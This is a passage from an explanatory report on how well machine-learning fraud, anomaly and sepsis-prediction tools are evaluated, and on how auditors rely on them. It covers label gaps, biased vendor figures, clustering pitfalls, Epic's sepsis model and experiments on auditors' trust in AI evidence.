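Missing labels distort precision and recall in different directions. Suppose that 20 companies out of 1,000 are fraudulent and the regulator has caught 8. A tool flags 20 companies: 6 of the 8 known frauds, 3 of the 12 hidden ones, and 11 honest companies. Going by the labels, recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and precision is 6 out of 20, or 30%. But the tool has actually found 9 of the 20 frauds, and 9 of its 20 flags are correct, so both are 45%. Precision looked too low because the three hidden frauds counted as false alarms, while recall looked too high because the tool was better at finding the kind of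 fraud that regulators find.

That is probably the usual pattern, because the tool was trained on frauds that regulators had found. The overestimated recall is the more dangerous error for auditors, because they use the tool to find what others have missed.

The definition of fraud also varies between datasets. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) uses data on Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022, in which 6,790 of 48,746 company-years (14%) are labelled fraudulent. That is about twenty times the rate in the American data. Chinese companies may commit more fraud, the label may cover lesser offences, or the regulator may catch more offences.

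An audit firm can create the same problem for itself if its staff investigate only the entries that a tool flags. Every bad entry they discover will be one the tool could already find, and the bad entries it missed will be labelled "good" in the data used to train the next version. The new version then learns to classify similar entries as good, and does well on a test that uses the same labels.

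### Small tests

If a vendor tests a tool on 10 bad invoices and it flags 9, the measured recall is 90%, but a tool with a true recall of only 56% would do at least that well in about one in 40 such tests. If the tool flags 90 out of 100, the plausible range for its true recall narrows to about 82% to 95%.

When bad items are rare, even a very large test set contains few of them. At the base rate in the journal example, someone would have to check 200,000 entries to find 100 bad ones. The fraud researchers had 146,045 company-years, but in their corrected comparison one method had 10 hits and the other had 8. Ten hits among about 350 companies flagged over six years is compatible with a true precision of about 1% to 5%, so a difference of two hits is too small to justify choosing one method over the other.

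A small test can overstate or understate a classifier's performance, but vendors have little reason to publish the bad results, so published figures tend to be too high. If vendors published every result, the errors would roughly cancel out, and auditors would find classifiers worse than reported about as often as better.

### Choosing the best of many models

The same selection happens inside the development team. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 70%, on the same 20 bad invoices and keeps the best. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the winner will flag 17 or 18 of the 20 on average, a measured recall of about 88%. On new invoices, its recall will fall back to 70%. Real versions tend to share mistakes, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but developers may try far more than 20 versions, which makes it larger.

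To avoid this, developers should choose between versions on a separate validation set and use the test set only once. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have. Gow notes that the original fraud paper doesn't describe how its authors chose RUSBoost's settings, including the number of trees. They used 3,000, but according to Walker, choosing the number on validation data gives 1,000. A reader can't rule out that someone picked 3,000 by looking at the test results, though the difference doesn't prove it.

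Picking the test period after seeing the results has the same effect. The original paper reported results for 2003 to 2008. The erratum puts more weight on 2003 to 2005, when RUSBoost still leads on NDCG@k. One argument for the shorter period is that the labels for later years are less complete. But 8 of the 9 hits in Walker's corrected run fall in those three years, and Gow is right to worry that this may simply be the period that suits the model best.

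### Artificial errors

Since known frauds are scarce, a developer may plant errors in real data and count how many the tool finds. The developer knows where every planted error is, including the ones the tool doesn't flag, so recall is easy to measure.

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. Suppose the developer takes 100,000 journal entries and multiplies 50 of the amounts by ten. Many of the altered amounts will be far outside the usual range for their accounts, and an anomaly detector will flag them. But a manager who wants to inflate revenue can spread the same sum over many entries of ordinary size. Honest mistakes can be just as hard to spot. In the FRC's retailer example, the faulty journals looked normal, and the tool flagged the correct ones.

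The people who plant errors to test a tool are often the ones who designed it. If they think of fraud as odd amounts and odd posting times, they will build a tool that flags those things and then plant errors of the same kind. The test will show that the tool detects the kind of fraud its designers expected, but a fraudster may do something different.

Planted errors are still worth using as a minimum standard, because a tool that misses tenfold errors is unlikely to catch subtle ones. A good result gives the auditor an idea of the best performance to hope for.

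Measured precision, however, may be slightly too low, because a few of the unaltered entries may already be wrong, like the hidden frauds.

### The Epic sepsis model

The clearest example of a gap between a vendor's figures and independent tests is Epic Systems' model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can be fatal if treated late. A later version largely closed the gap. Epic makes the patient-record software used in more than half of American hospitals, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model after its release in 2018.

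Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, compared with a sepsis rate of 7% among all patients.

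Much of the difference came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills, which different hospitals fill in differently. Epic had also dated the start of each case to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. In his view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

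The model also had a leak, because antibiotics were one of its inputs. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured the effect. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The scores largely reflected what doctors already suspected. An audit tool would have the same flaw if its inputs included whether an entry was later reversed, since accountants reverse entries after finding the mistake.

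Distribution shift lowered the Epic sepsis model's performance at some hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It adopted the international definition of sepsis, changed the type of model, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four hospital systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version's AUC on the same patients was lower at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84. When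 the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the sepsis, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

So on this measure the vendor's figure is now about right. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. All four hospital systems in the test first adjusted the new model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that step.

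Even with the new version, between 74% and 87% of alerts were false when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood-count result, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as misses, recall there falls from 60% to about 42%.

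The choice of labels also affects measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores with three established definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, any of which a seller could truthfully quote.

Finally, the result depends on what the tester counts as one prediction. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, but researchers commonly take only the highest score before sepsis began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when they used only the highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. A vendor of journal-entry software could count a fraudulent client as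 caught if any one of its entries had a high score. An auditor who reviews flagged entries one at a time should ask for the precision per entry.

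## What can the output of a clustering tool show?

Researchers could test the sepsis model's predictions because they later knew which patients had sepsis. An auditor who clusters a client's journals has no record of the correct groups to compare the results with. The groups may still give the auditor a place to start looking, but their quality is harder to judge than a classifier's.

### How k-means works

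One of the simplest and most common clustering methods is k-means, where *k* is the number of groups the user wants. It treats each item as a point, with one coordinate for each feature, and proceeds in steps:

1. Choose *k* starting centres, often *k* of the items picked at random.
2. Put each item in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the items in its group.
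4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item changes group.

Take four journals and ask for two groups:

| Journal | Amount | Time posted |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 09:00 |
| B | £1,010 | 23:00 |
| C | £1,100 | 09:00 |
| D | £1,110 | 23:00 |

Suppose the tool measures amounts in pounds and times in hours, and starts with A and D as the centres. B differs from A by 10 pounds and 14 hours, a straight-line distance of about 17, but is 100 away from D, so it joins A. C joins D for the same reason. The centres move to £1,005 and £1,105, both at 16:00. Nothing changes in the next round, which leaves the journals grouped by amount.

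If the same amounts are in thousands of pounds, A and C are only 0.1 apart, while A and B are still 14 apart. From the same start, the tool now puts C with A and B with D, so it groups the journals by hour.

Neither grouping is wrong. An auditor looking for payments just below an approval limit would want the first, and one looking for late-night postings would want the second. The choice of units determined which grouping the tool produced, probably without anyone noticing.

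The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. In this example, that makes the two groupings almost equally good. The total squared distance from the journals to the centres of their groups, which k-means is designed to minimise, is 3.96 if we group by hour and 4.04 if we group by amount. Rescaling gives the two features equal weight, but the auditor may have good reason to care more about one of them. It also leaves other problems, such as a 24-hour scale that puts 23:00 and 01:00 22 hours apart instead of two.

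The result also depends on the starting centres. With amounts in thousands, four of the six possible starting pairs lead to the grouping by hour. If the tool starts with A and C, or with B and D, it groups by amount and stops there, even though the total squared distance is 196, compared with 0.01 for the grouping by hour. Users therefore often run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

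### Why there is no accuracy figure

Nobody can calculate an accuracy figure for the four journals, because they have no correct groups. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that this is true of clustering in general, because whether a cluster is good depends on what the user wants it for. Some users only want a convenient way to divide the data. For example, an auditor who splits a year's sales into five groups to sample from each doesn't need the groups to be real.

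Other users hope to discover a real division, such as a second business running through the same books, but real data usually have several. Journal entries can be divided by subsidiary, by type of transaction, by who posted them, or by whether they are honest or fraudulent. A tool might recover any of these divisions or none. In Hennig's example of an attitude survey, men and women are real categories, but their answers may not differ enough to form separate clusters.

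Some measures of clustering quality, such as the silhouette, need no labels. The silhouette compares how far an item is from the rest of its own cluster with how far it is from the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high average means that the clusters are compact and well separated. In the journal example, the grouping by amount scores 0.83 when amounts are in pounds, and the grouping by hour scores 0.99 when amounts are in thousands of pounds. Both scores are high, so the auditor can't use the silhouette to decide which grouping to use. Compactness and separation can also conflict with each other, which is why Hennig's later *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) reports such qualities separately instead of combining them into one score.

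Anything like an accuracy figure requires labels from outside the tool. The adjusted Rand index checks, for every pair of items, whether the clusters and the labels agree on keeping the pair together or apart. It corrects for chance, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random grouping. If both 23:00 journals are fraudulent, the grouping by hour scores 1 and the grouping by amount scores −0.5. If the two larger journals are the fraudulent ones, the scores swap.

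### Different runs, different clusters

Musco, Yin and Neamtiu, in *SmokeOut*, tested how far clustering results depend on the software. They ran every available combination of 7 algorithms and 7 popular toolkits 30 times on each of 162 datasets. The datasets came with labels, which let them score every run with the adjusted Rand index.

On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, k-means with random starting points scored from −0.02 to 0.54 in most toolkits. The scores bunched at the two ends, so a user who ran it once could get a fairly good match or one no better than chance. Another method, expectation-maximisation, fits overlapping bell-shaped groups to the data. On a dataset of skin diseases, its best of 30 runs in the scikit-learn toolkit scored about 0.35, below its worst run in MATLAB (0.41) or Weka (0.52).

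Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by merging the most similar items first, uses no randomness. Its results usually agreed across toolkits, but on the voting data R scored 0.67, scikit-learn 0.59 and MATLAB 0.33.

Musco and colleagues used each toolkit's default settings and did not trace the causes of these gaps, so some may come from different defaults rather than faulty code. Weka, for example, rescales the data by default. On one dataset, every other toolkit matched the labels perfectly with an improved version of k-means, while Weka scored at most about 0.4. Its developers advised turning the rescaling off. But on several credit-approval datasets, Weka reached 0.5 while the others stayed at 0. As with the four journals, rescaling can help or hurt, and a user without labels cannot tell which has happened.

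Across all 162 datasets, the median score for k-means was about 0.07 even in its best run. This is a reason for auditors not to expect good and bad entries to fall into separate clusters. It doesn't make k-means a bad method, since the labels may mark differences that have little to do with how the items group together.

### Making a new method look good

Choosing the method that wins in published comparisons may not protect an auditor from these problems, because such comparisons can easily mislead. Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, where they set out to make Rock, a method Beer had helped to invent, look better than it was.

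They first chose the data, trying up to 100 variants of an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents. The variants differed in the number of points and the amount of noise, and they kept the one on which Rock had the largest lead. Rock scored 0.79 on that variant, using an index similar to the adjusted Rand index, which was 0.36 more than its best rival. With less noise, the rival DBSCAN did better than Rock.

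DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and leaves isolated ones out. Its two main settings are how close points must be and how many of them make a group. With ordinary settings, it scored 0.0007 on the chosen dataset. When the researchers tuned both methods, DBSCAN's score rose to 0.83, while Rock's stayed at 0.79 because its default setting was already the best. Someone could therefore have made Rock look better than DBSCAN by leaving DBSCAN untuned.

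The researchers also varied the random numbers used to generate the data. On a version of the crescents where DBSCAN usually did best, Rock did just as well on some of the 100 random draws. A researcher who tried only one draw might have gotten one of these without knowing it was unusual.

The researchers tuned the settings by comparing the clusters with the correct labels, which an auditor doesn't have. An auditor could therefore reach DBSCAN's score of 0.83 only by luck or by choosing the settings some other way.

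Ullmann and colleagues cite a check on methods for preparing molecular data, in which new methods did worse in neutral tests than in the papers that introduced them but still beat more than half of the competing methods. So when a paper reports that its new method beat others, that is some evidence in the method's favour, though weaker than it looks. Ullmann and colleagues don't estimate how often inventors of clustering methods exaggerate.

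### When a classifier predicts the clusters

Since clusters have no accuracy figure, some researchers have tried to produce one with a classifier. They run the clustering tool, then train a classifier using each item's cluster as its label. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, they conclude that the clusters are real.

In *Evaluation of technology clubs by clustering*, Andres, Otero and Amavilah (2021) found this mistake in studies that sort countries by their level of technology. To demonstrate the problem, they generated random data with no groups in it, 100 datasets at each of seven sizes. They used k-means to divide each dataset into three to six clusters, then trained classifiers to predict the clusters. A well-tuned neural network was right about 99% of the time. When the data did contain groups, but k-means was set to find the wrong number of them, the network was right 99.8%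 of the time or more.

This happens because k-means puts each item with the nearest centre, which divides the data with straight boundaries. The classifier only has to learn where those boundaries are. In the journal example, the rule "over £1,055" perfectly predicts the grouping by amount, and "after 16:00" perfectly predicts the grouping by hour. Testing the classifier on new items wouldn't expose the mistake, because k-means would assign those items by the same boundaries.

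When a vendor says that a tool "assigns transactions to risk segments with 99% accuracy", the auditor should ask where the labels used to measure accuracy came from. If they came from the clustering itself, the 99% shows only that one program can reproduce another's output.

A simple classifier, such as a short decision tree, is useful for describing the clusters in words an auditor can follow, for example "over £1,055, posted by head office".

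Andres and colleagues recommend checking whether the data contain any groups by fitting models with different numbers of bell-shaped groups and comparing them on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups. A clear peak in the score at five groups suggests that the data contain five, and data without groups should produce no clear peak. But accounting amounts are usually lopsided, with many small entries and a few huge ones, so the model may need several bell shapes to fit a single group.

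### Clustering without code

Auditors can now do all this with a few clicks. *Codeless Machine Learning for Auditors* (Kaskadanis and Christakou, 2022), written by two internal auditors at Eurobank for ICAEW's data analytics community, demonstrates it in Microsoft's Power BI. The data describe about 9,000 credit-card holders over six months, with one row per customer.

The auditor first looks at the statistics for each column, removes a row with no credit limit, and checks which columns rise and fall together. The auditor then makes a scatter plot of each customer's balance against purchases and selects the option "Automatically find clusters". Power BI returns three clusters, which seem to follow balance size. A separate k-means chart also gives three. The auditor then picks out the customers with unusually high purchases, confirms them with an outlier chart, and may investigate a sample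 of them for fraud.

The guide includes some sensible checks. It has the auditor look for missing values before clustering, warns that its data cleaning is incomplete, and names two methods for choosing the number of clusters, one based on the silhouette. But it applies neither method and keeps the automatically chosen number, three. Microsoft's *Apply clustering techniques* likewise explains that Power BI picks a number if the user leaves the box blank, and moves straight from creating the clusters to analysing them.

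The guide also doesn't rerun the clustering to check whether the same groups appear, or test it on known frauds. The data don't record any frauds, so nobody can tell whether any of the outliers are fraudsters. The guide doesn't suggest sampling the customers who look normal, either.

The outlier chart confirms the scatter plot less strongly than it appears to. It uses Cook's distance, which measures how far a line fitted to the data would move if one point were removed. Customers with extreme purchases tend to stand out on both charts for the same reason, so the charts aren't independent evidence. Sorting the customers by purchases would probably have found many of the same people.

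Kaskadanis and Christakou's guide is only a short introduction, and they do say that auditors should understand the techniques they use, particularly in external audit. But that warning is easy to miss. *Teaching codeless machine learning to auditors* (OECD, 2023), a student-written entry in a catalogue of AI tools, lists among the guide's benefits that users don't need a deep understanding of the technical concepts.

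### The retailer's journals

The FRC's example of the listed retailer has more safeguards. It shows how an audit team might notice that an anomaly detector has gone wrong, but because it is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how well such tools perform.

The firm considers two kinds of model for finding unusual journal entries. One applies statistical techniques to each client's journals. The other is a neural network, trained afresh on each client's current and past journals, which picks out entries that break the usual patterns. The FRC accepts either, provided the auditor can see which features made an entry look unusual.

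Neither model is likely to catch misconduct that has become routine at the client. Suppose a manager inflates revenue by posting £2,000 a day from an account that has nothing to do with sales. A single entry like that would stand out, but after a year there are 365 such entries and they look routine. If the scheme began years ago, the neural network will have learned it as normal.

One of the firm's rules covers this gap by flagging combinations of accounts that its specialists consider unusual. It flags these combinations however often they appear, because it relies on the specialists' knowledge of accounting rather than on the client's habits.

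The firm has to decide how much weight to give its rules, which return a yes or no, and the model, which returns a degree of unusualness. The FRC notes that an entry may not count as high-risk if it breaks only one rule. But the manager's entries might break only the rule about accounts and look normal to the model. Unless that rule carries enough weight to push an entry over the threshold by itself, the tool would still miss them. The firm experiments with data to set the weights, and finds that the new tool usually marks about as many entries as the old rules did, or fewer. The number of marked entries gives some indication of the workload, but it doesn't measure how many frauds the tool catches.

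Teams must use the tool if the journals are complete and accurate and contain the necessary fields, unless other work has already reduced the risk of fraud enough. They must also work out why the model flagged each entry as unusual, and watch for signs that the tool works poorly on this client's entries in general.

This requirement leads the team to the misdescribed journals. Suppose that 100 journals are described as "rent". Ten are real rent payments of £20,000, and 90 are cleaning bills of £500 that someone has described wrongly. The tool flags the ten real payments because most "rent" in the data is about £500. If the team only checked whether those ten were correct, it would clear them and move on, but asking why correct values looked unusual will lead it to the other 90.

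The team in the FRC's example also records why it believes the problem goes no further. Separate FRC guidance requires the firm to document the tool as well. The example can't show how often a real team, with a deadline and a long list of flags, would ask the same question.

### Purchases at two companies

*Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (Herreros-Martínez, Magdalena-Benedicto and colleagues, 2024) is a field study of about 66,000 real purchase records from 2021, worth €343 million in total, at two companies in one multinational group. The companies had no labels showing which purchases were improper, and the aim was to give their specialists a list of cases to investigate.

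Most columns held categories, such as the supplier or the person who approved the order. K-means works only with numbers, so the researchers replaced each category with a number, for example the median value of its orders, and tried four ways of doing this. At the first company, checking one column at a time flagged 2,286 purchases with one method and 4,721 with another.

The clusters were weak. By the researchers' own standard, a silhouette above 0.5 indicates a reasonable structure, but the versions they chose scored 0.41 at the first company and 0.34 at the second. They used the clusters anyway and gave each purchase a point for each of four signs:

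- It belonged to a cluster with less than 1% of the purchases.
- Its own silhouette was negative, meaning it was closer to another cluster than to its own.
- An isolation forest ranked it in the most unusual 1%. This method splits the data at random again and again, and unusual items tend to end up alone after fewer splits.
- It was an outlier in at least one column.

| | First company | Second company |
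|---|---|---|
| Purchases analysed | 27,721 | 37,938 |
| No signs | 21,895 | 33,811 |
| One sign | 5,624 | 3,926 |
| Two signs | 202 | 141 |
| Three signs | 0 | 60 |

Flagging every purchase with at least one sign would mean checking 21% of them at the first company and 11% at the second. Herreros-Martínez and colleagues wanted a more manageable list, and starting from the top gives a much more manageable one. They had already dropped two methods from the column-by-column check that flagged too many purchases. They also set the 1% cut-off to fit the time the specialists had, so the isolation forest would have flagged about 1% of the purchases even if all of them were proper.

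The 60 purchases at the top may look more suspicious than they are, because two of their three signs come from the same weak clusters and partly repeat each other. The isolation forest flagged none of the 60.

The study doesn't report what the specialists found. Of the 60 purchases, 50 may have been improper, or none. Without that result, nobody can calculate the method's precision, let alone its recall, and a company can't tell whether the list was worth reviewing.

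### What an auditor can test

An auditor can test the stability of the groups without any labels. The auditor reruns the tool with different starting points, with a random tenth of the entries removed, and with the features rescaled, then compares the results using the adjusted Rand index. If the groups change a lot, any one grouping is largely an accident. Stable groups are not necessarily useful. With amounts in pounds, the four journals fall into the same groups from every starting pair, but those groups don't help someone looking for late-night postings.

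Auditors can run a stronger test with known errors. If last year's audit found 40 bad entries, the auditor can run the tool on last year's journals and count how many of the 40 the tool flags, or how many fall in clusters the team would have chosen to inspect. With labeled entries, the auditor can measure an anomaly detector's recall and precision, as with any classifier. If known errors are scarce, a firm can use planted ones, despite their limits.

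The remaining test is whether the tool helps the auditor find more than existing methods do. The purchasing specialists could have received a shuffled list of the tool's 60 top-ranked purchases, 60 chosen by the company's old rules and 60 picked at random, without being told how each one was chosen. If they found 12 improper purchases among the tool's 60 and one among the random 60, the tool would clearly be better than random selection. But if the old rules had selected the same 12, the tool would have added nothing to the audit.

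## Do auditors rely on these tools too much or too little?

Researchers have studied how auditors use these tools mostly by giving practising auditors a fictional case and varying the description of the tool or the people behind it. In some of these experiments auditors gave a tool's findings too little weight, and in others they relied on a tool for bad reasons. Most of the tools are not classifiers, and several of the cases concern estimates of figures that nobody can look up, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans.

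### An AI system that disagrees with the bank

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors give less weight to evidence from an AI system than to the same evidence from a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, who averaged about four years' experience.

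Each participant played the auditor in charge at the fictional Heartland National Bank. A bank sets aside an allowance for the losses it expects on its loans, and a smaller allowance raises its profit. The allowance depends partly on the value of the property borrowers have pledged. Heartland put a higher value on that property than the audit firm did, and the firm's grading of the loans suggested that the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million. Participants proposed an adjustment after Heartland's managers said they were confident in their method and would prefer no adjustment.

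The researchers told about half of the participants that the firm's loan grades came from its human valuation specialists, and the rest that they came from "Amadeus", the firm's AI system. Amadeus is a kind of classifier because it assigns each loan a grade. Both groups read that the grades were reasonably accurate and that the firm approved of them as audit evidence.

The researchers also varied how Heartland had updated its property values. In one version its loan officers used their judgement and a mixture of methods, and in the other the bank applied monthly market data by a fixed procedure. These were the average adjustments:

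| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Fixed procedure | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank used a fixed procedure, auditors with the AI evidence proposed $8.6 million less than auditors with the human evidence. That gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the gap was only $2.2 million and could easily be due to chance.

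Both groups rated the bank's evidence more highly because of the fixed procedure. But the higher rating clearly lowered the adjustment only among auditors whose own evidence came from the AI system. The procedure was not much safer, because the managers could still choose its price indices, and they had chosen the two most favourable of three.

The result is less secure than the size of the gap suggests. The researchers dropped 29 of 199 responses because the participants could not correctly say where the firm's evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. This removed 12 of the 47 people who had the AI system and the fixed procedure, but only 3 of the 50 who had the human specialists and the loan officers, so the remaining groups are no longer quite random. With everyone included, there is only weak evidence that the bank's method changes how auditors treat AI. If the method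 made no difference, a result at least as strong in the predicted direction would occur 16% of the time, compared with 2% after the exclusions.

The experiment also has no correct answer to compare the adjustments with. Auditors who heard from human specialists proposed roughly 70–80% of the possible $28 million, and they may have trusted the specialists too much. The participants had no figures for Amadeus's past performance, so they could not have matched their reliance to it. The experiment shows algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, but it doesn't show that $11.2 million was too low.

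The result held when the researchers adjusted separately for two worries that might have made some of the discounting sensible. Participants worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the specialists', and they thought managers would be harder to persuade with AI evidence. An auditor who expects the client to dismiss a computer's figure may ask for less from the start.

Auditors in 2026 may also react differently. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, and the case was set at the end of 2017. The earlier paper suggests that auditors might rely on such systems more as they become familiar with them, but it also cites research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

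### Letting auditors provide input

If auditors distrust a system that gives them a finished answer, a firm could let them contribute to the answer. Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, studied how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. Aversion isn't limited to seniors a few years into the job, since the study's highly experienced participants also hesitated more over evidence from an AI system than over evidence from human specialists, according to Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *New Findings from University of Alabama Update Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

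An auditor's input can improve a tool if it supplies a fact missing from the tool's data, such as a factory closure. It can also merely make the auditor feel in charge. An auditor who has chosen one of the assumptions may find the result harder to doubt, and would then rely on the tool more even though its performance had not changed. To separate these two effects, a researcher would have to let some auditors provide input that does not affect the output.

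Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors are likely to judge evidence by its source, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. If so, aversion to these tools should be worst late in an audit, when auditors are tired and short of time.

### A tool with a reputation for sophistication

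In another experiment, auditors relied on a tool's reputation. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study of 84 external auditors, recruited through one researcher's professional network. The auditors judged whether a client had valued one of its business units reasonably. If a unit is worth less than its value in the accounts, the company must write down goodwill (the amount it paid for the business beyond the value of its identifiable assets) and report a lower profit.

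The client's managers had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions in the analysis that made the value too high. They told some auditors that the engagement partner, who leads the audit, thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and told the others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

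Auditors who thought the partner wanted less scepticism gave too much weight to the evidence that suited the partner, but only if they also believed the tool was sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference.

The researchers attribute this to what auditors expect from their supervisor. If the partner has complained about too much scepticism, an auditor with a sophisticated tool expects a better evaluation for reaching the conclusion the client prefers. An auditor whose partner has complained about too little scepticism worries more about missing a misstatement. Accepting the inflated value would repeat the fault the partner criticised, and having used a sophisticated tool would not be much of an excuse.

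The researchers also call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of other qualities. But a halo effect alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the tool sounded just as impressive under either partner. The tool's reputation seems to affect auditors only when they have a reason to want the easier conclusion.

I would be more cautious about the null result than about the effect that did appear. If the 84 auditors were divided evenly, each combination of partner and tool had about 21 people, and a comparison of two groups that small will miss a moderate effect more often than it finds one. Accounting Today doesn't give the size of the effect that appeared.

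Auditors also can't tell from the word "sophisticated" how many errors a tool catches. The way a firm describes an AI tool's ability to adapt influences how much people trust and rely on it, according to a Gies College of Business (2025) account of research by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, who both worked on the Heartland experiment. A firm that promotes a new tool to its own staff can therefore lead them to rely on it more without telling them anything about its recall or precision.

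### False alarms and rewards

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, gave practising auditors red flags from a data-analytics tool and varied how often such flags were false alarms. Auditors were less sceptical when the false-alarm rate was higher. Consistently rewarding scepticism made auditors significantly more sceptical overall, but not when the false-alarm rate was high and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement. The published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

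Some of this is reasonable, because a flag from a tool with a precision of 4% deserves less alarm than one from a tool with a precision of 50%. But at the costs in the earlier journal example, an item with a 4% chance of being bad is still well worth checking, so an auditor who stops following up such flags is relying on the tool too little.

The auditor may not see it that way, because a false alarm takes an hour from the auditor's own time budget this week, while the loss from a missed fraud falls mostly on investors and the firm, perhaps years later. That loss may never be traced to a flag the auditor cleared. A reward for scepticism can offset one lost hour, but twenty false alarms in a row take far more time, which may be why the rewards stopped working.

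Rewards can even do harm. NC State (2021) summarises three experiments by Joe Brazel, one of the researchers in the false-alarm study, with Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer. In these experiments, rewarding "costly" scepticism, which was appropriate at the time but led to extra costs, could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks that contained red flags. A firm that wants its staff to follow up a noisy tool's flags will therefore probably do better to reduce the false alarms than to reward staff for putting up with them.

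### Tests that someone else built

In a 2025 experiment, Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave 173 audit practitioners a case in which a data-analytics test showed that a company's sales mostly agreed with its other data and with industry trends. One section of the data did not agree, which raised the possibility of fraud. The participants had to form their own expectation of sales and decide whether the audit needed more work.

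All of them had the same red flag, but the researchers varied who had built the test. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports how many participants said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management:

| Who built the test | Followed up the red flag |
|---|---|
| The participant | 54% |
| Someone else | 26% |
| Someone else, with a memo explaining how | 34% |

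The researchers explain this by psychological ownership. They expected auditors to take less action over a test that did not feel like their own (NC State, 2025). This matters for classifiers because auditors almost always use ones built by the firm's specialists or a vendor, and the audit team first opens them at the client.

The memo is a weaker remedy than it sounds. Brazel calls the improvement from 26% to 34% substantial, but with about 58 people in each group, that is a difference of about five people, and on those percentages alone it could be chance. The gap between 54% and 26% is much too large to be chance. But the scenario only asked participants to imagine they had built the test. Someone who had spent days building one might care even more about its results, or be too proud of it to notice its faults.

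A sense of ownership helped in this case because the red flag was the important part of the output. It could do harm if the tool had missed something, because an auditor who built the classifier and sees no flags has more reason than a stranger to believe that the journals are clean. Every test in the experiment showed a problem, so we can't learn from it whether owners also over-trust their tools when nothing is flagged.

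### What AI does to an auditor's standing

Auditors may also resist AI because it makes them feel less competent. In two experiments, which the researchers describe in an account published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received good advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI. Those who had first thought about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones, were significantly more likely to discount the advice. They also thought less of the specialist, even though the specialist's qualifications and conclusions did not vary.

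The discounting disappeared when auditors thought about their strongest skills instead. In the second experiment, these auditors gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did. The researchers conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may be self-protection. According to Gies College of Business (2026), they suggest that firms call AI training "skill building" rather than "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack expertise.

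Since the advice was good, giving it more weight was an improvement. But a confident auditor might accept bad advice from an AI system just as readily. To find out, the researchers would have to give some participants poor advice and see whether confident auditors reject it. Until someone does, a firm can't know whether the exercise makes auditors better judges of AI or only more willing to accept its advice.

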